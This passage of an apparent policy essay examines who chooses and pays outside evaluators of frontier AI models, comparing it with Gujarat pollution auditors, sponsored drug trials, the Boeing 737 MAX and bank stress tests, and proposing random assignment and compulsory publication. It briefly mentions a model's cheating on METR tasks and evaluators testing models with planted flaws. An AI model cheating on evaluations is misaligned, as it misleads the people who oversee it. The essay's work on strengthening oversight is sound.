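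Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and had given each of them different terms. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

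OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally.

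The access is not what Altman promised, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's, though Ahmad may well be right that the access is deep in places. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's better argument is that the pilots can grow. It has already agreed with Transluce on the outline of a second assessment, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027 and include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. It also extended the Hugging Face investigation twice when the evaluators found gaps.

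### The latest reviews

METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports since the new agreement. On 20 October it published a review of the August risk report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research, a subject on which it had found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May. Later that month, NPR mentioned growing concern in the field over a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly.

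Results from OpenAI's pilots will take longer. Transluce's six weeks will run into January 2027, and Apollo has until spring to finish its on-site work. Transluce has promised to report the conditions it worked under in the evaluators' own AEF-1 format, so readers can see how much OpenAI refused to show it.

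## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the private evaluators they gave access to in 2026, and new audit laws in Illinois and California let developers choose and pay their auditors. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether this biases the results, because there have been few outside evaluations and nobody knows what most of them should have found. Other industries have much longer experience with this arrangement, and economists tested it in one industry with a controlled experiment.

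### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the rules, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

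A factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

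- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

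Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges check plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where few of the true readings fell. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

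The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, mostly because they polluted water less. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

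The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board's penalties help explain this. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over. So honest reports changed a factory's behaviour mainly when it had reason to fear a penalty.

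The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one achieved, though two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after the colleges had checked their work there. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, for example, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. Some false reporting continued even with all four parts in place.

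Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed fee (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The new rules also require checks on auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*).

In a parallel trial, the state used retired officials to double its own inspections of some plants from two to four a year. Preliminary results from 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds studies of development programmes, show that inspectors cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. The results do not show whether more frequent government inspections work better than well-paid, randomly assigned auditors.

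### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table gives its main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 other studies found a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

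| Outcome | Risk ratio for sponsored studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who gets which treatment) | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | Not rated |
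| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not rated |

The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, and the review found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. An auditor who checked only these standard methods would have missed the bias.

A sponsor can influence a study in other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. These correspond to five of the seven tasks in a safety experiment. A drug company could, for instance, run a trial perfectly but compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Similarly, an AI developer could follow good procedures but choose a test that its model was likely to pass.

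Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive", which seems too strong given the quality ratings. Companies may also pay mostly for trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias. But this selection can't easily explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that sponsors commonly make agreements that limit academic authors' independence.

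Drug regulators deal with this problem without taking over the trials. In the United States, a company must send its plan to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. The company then runs the trial and hands over the data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can redo the analysis, and inspectors can visit hospitals to compare their records with what the company submitted. The law also requires companies to register many trials and post their results, so outsiders can notice if a company doesn't report a trial's results.

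The FDA thus shares control over the question, design and analysis, and keeps the final decision. It can insist on seeing the data because the company can't sell the drug without its approval. No Western government has that power over frontier models.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing staff do part of the agency's certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

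The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors of that type.

The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Business Jet Traveler reports that congressional investigators found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had not passed on important safety information. One of these employees had raised concerns within Boeing in 2016, but the FAA didn't hear about them.

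The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency. It also described heavy financial pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus plane.

These crashes show that a regulator can keep the final decision and still fail to control the risk, because it depends on the company to tell it what the tests mean. An AI regulator that could block a release but had only the developer's system card as evidence would be in much the same position. The crashes don't show that delegation always fails, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer.

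The FAA might have caught the problem if it had done more of the testing itself, but a company can influence a regulator's own tests too. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which the agency ran while deciding whether to let the plane fly again. The DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but it also doubted that the agency's current structure could reliably spot future high-risk problems in the work it delegated to Boeing.

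### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve does most of the testing to see whether large banks in the United States could survive a severe recession. It invents a recession, with figures for measures such as unemployment and house prices, and collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments. Its staff run the data through its own models to estimate each bank's losses. It then publishes each bank's results and uses them to help decide how much capital the bank must hold.

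A bank can't choose a lenient tester, and the public can compare banks because they all face the same test. But the Federal Reserve still depends on the banks for accurate data, and a mistake in its models can affect every bank's result. The Fed has traditionally kept parts of its models secret so that banks can't arrange their business just to pass. Banks complain that the secrecy makes errors harder to find, and AI evaluators who keep their test questions secret can expect the same complaint.

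The table shows who held each of the seven tasks.

| Task | Gujarat, new system | US drug trials | 737 MAX | US bank stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and threshold | Public authorities | Company, with FDA review | FAA | Federal Reserve |
| Design the test | Public authorities | Company, with FDA review | Mostly Boeing, under FAA rules | Federal Reserve |
| Supply what is tested | Factory | Company | Boeing | Banks, as data |
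| Run the test | Assigned auditor | Company | Mostly Boeing | Federal Reserve |
| Analyse the results | Auditor, with checks by colleges | Company, then FDA | Mostly Boeing, including staff acting for the FAA | Federal Reserve |
| Publish or report | Auditor, to the board | Company, under disclosure rules; FDA | Boeing, to the FAA | Federal Reserve |
| Decide what follows | Board | FDA | FAA | Federal Reserve |

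A public body made the final decision in every case, including the one that ended in disaster. Unlike the other bodies, the FAA did or checked little of the analysis.

### Choosing among honest evaluators

A developer can get a misleading report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators independently test a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can choose which report to publish, it needs only one of them to miss. The chance that all three find the danger is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the developer has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report.

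If someone assigns one evaluator at random, the chance of a clean report falls to 30%. If all three must publish and any alarm stops the release, the model is released only when all three miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.3³, or about 3%.

Strict rules also stop safe models. If each of the three evaluators has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

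| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the best of three reports | 66% | 0.1% |
| One evaluator, assigned at random | 30% | 10% |
| All three publish, and two alarms stop the release | 22% | 3% |
| All three publish, and any alarm stops the release | 3% | 27% |

The two-alarm rule is better than a single random evaluator on both counts, but it still misses many more dangerous models than the any-alarm rule. Which rule is best depends on how bad a missed danger would be and how common dangerous models are. If 10 models in 100 were dangerous, the any-alarm rule would catch nearly all 10 but would also stop about 24 safe ones. A closer investigation would therefore be a more sensible response to a single alarm than an automatic ban.

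The 3% figure also depends heavily on the evaluators' errors being independent. Suppose 20% of dangerous models have a flaw that no existing test can find, and each evaluator independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but the chance that all three miss rises from 3% to about 20%. AI evaluators share methods, training and sometimes staff, so a third similar team might add little. A team with different methods would be more valuable, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

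### How well the comparisons fit AI

Gujarat's board could check its auditors because pollution has a measurable level and a legal limit. Drug trials likewise measure outcomes chosen in advance, such as survival. Hacking challenges for AI models have outcomes that are almost as clear. But METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended on how METR counted cheating, so a second evaluator would have had no true figure to check the estimate against.

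A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator would therefore be a bad idea for alignment tests, because it would encourage evaluators to make the same judgement. A better check would be to give evaluators some models with flaws that researchers had planted, as the AuditBench experiments did, and see who found them. Evaluators who did well might still miss flaws that arose naturally, but the public would have some evidence of their skill.

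Frontier models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. A drug stays the same molecule through years of trials, but a test of a frontier model can be out of date within weeks. The 737 MAX is an example of the risk of treating a new version as a small change. It was the twelfth derivative of a plane first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing designs. The EU's code of practice creates a similar risk by letting developers skip outside testing of a model they consider about as safe as an earlier one.

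The shortage of evaluators is the biggest difference from Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. The few qualified AI teams also specialise, so it makes no sense to choose at random between a biology team and an alignment team. There may be only two or three candidates for each kind of test.

Having few evaluators could help, because each has more to lose if the public learns that its work is poor. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but they think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

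### Remedies for conflicts of interest

Pooling fees in a common fund stops a developer from paying an evaluator more for being lenient. Gujarat's experience suggests the fee must also be high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. In AI, the fund would also need to cover computing power, which OpenAI supplied free for the Hugging Face investigation.

Developers can also influence evaluators they don't pay. METR, which works unpaid, left some things out of its reports to protect its relationships with developers. Gujarat's plants were legally required to accept the auditors assigned to them, although this was hard to enforce, and about 30% of plants in each system submitted no audit. A fund that chose AI evaluators would need a similar legal right of access for them, or developers could refuse to let them in.

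Assigning testers at random prevents a developer from shopping for a favourable report, but it requires several qualified testers. A public body could keep a list of them for each type of risk and draw from it at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest.

Assignments should probably last more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and evaluators would certainly need time to learn a frontier developer's internal systems. Rotating evaluators while developers still choose them is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, but the plant chose the next auditor, and false reports were common.

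**Cooling-off periods and limits on other financial ties**

An evaluator may go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators come from AI companies and may still own shares in the company they're evaluating, which they often can't sell for some time. An evaluation firm may also want other business from the developer. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud.

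The experiments in Gujarat didn't test any of these restrictions, and a long ban on moving between jobs would shrink an already small field. It would do less harm to bar people only from evaluating companies in which they own shares or where they recently worked. Banning evaluators from selling consulting services to the companies they evaluate would also do little harm, because most of the good evaluators are small nonprofits that don't depend on consulting.

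**Compulsory publication** of every outside evaluation would stop a developer from commissioning three reports and releasing only the most favourable. This would work even if the developer still chose and paid all the evaluators, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get hired again. It needs no more evaluators than there are now, so it would be the easiest of the four options to introduce quickly.

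The rule has to apply before anyone knows the result. As with drug trials, developers and evaluators could register each test when they agree to it, listing the model, the question and the expected date. They could still withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, but they would have to publish the overall finding. Evaluators should also publish as much of the evidence as is safe, because Cochrane's review shows that a sponsored study's conclusions can be more favorable than its results. A register would most affect evaluations like SecureBio's review for Anthropic, which currently needs the company's approval to be published.
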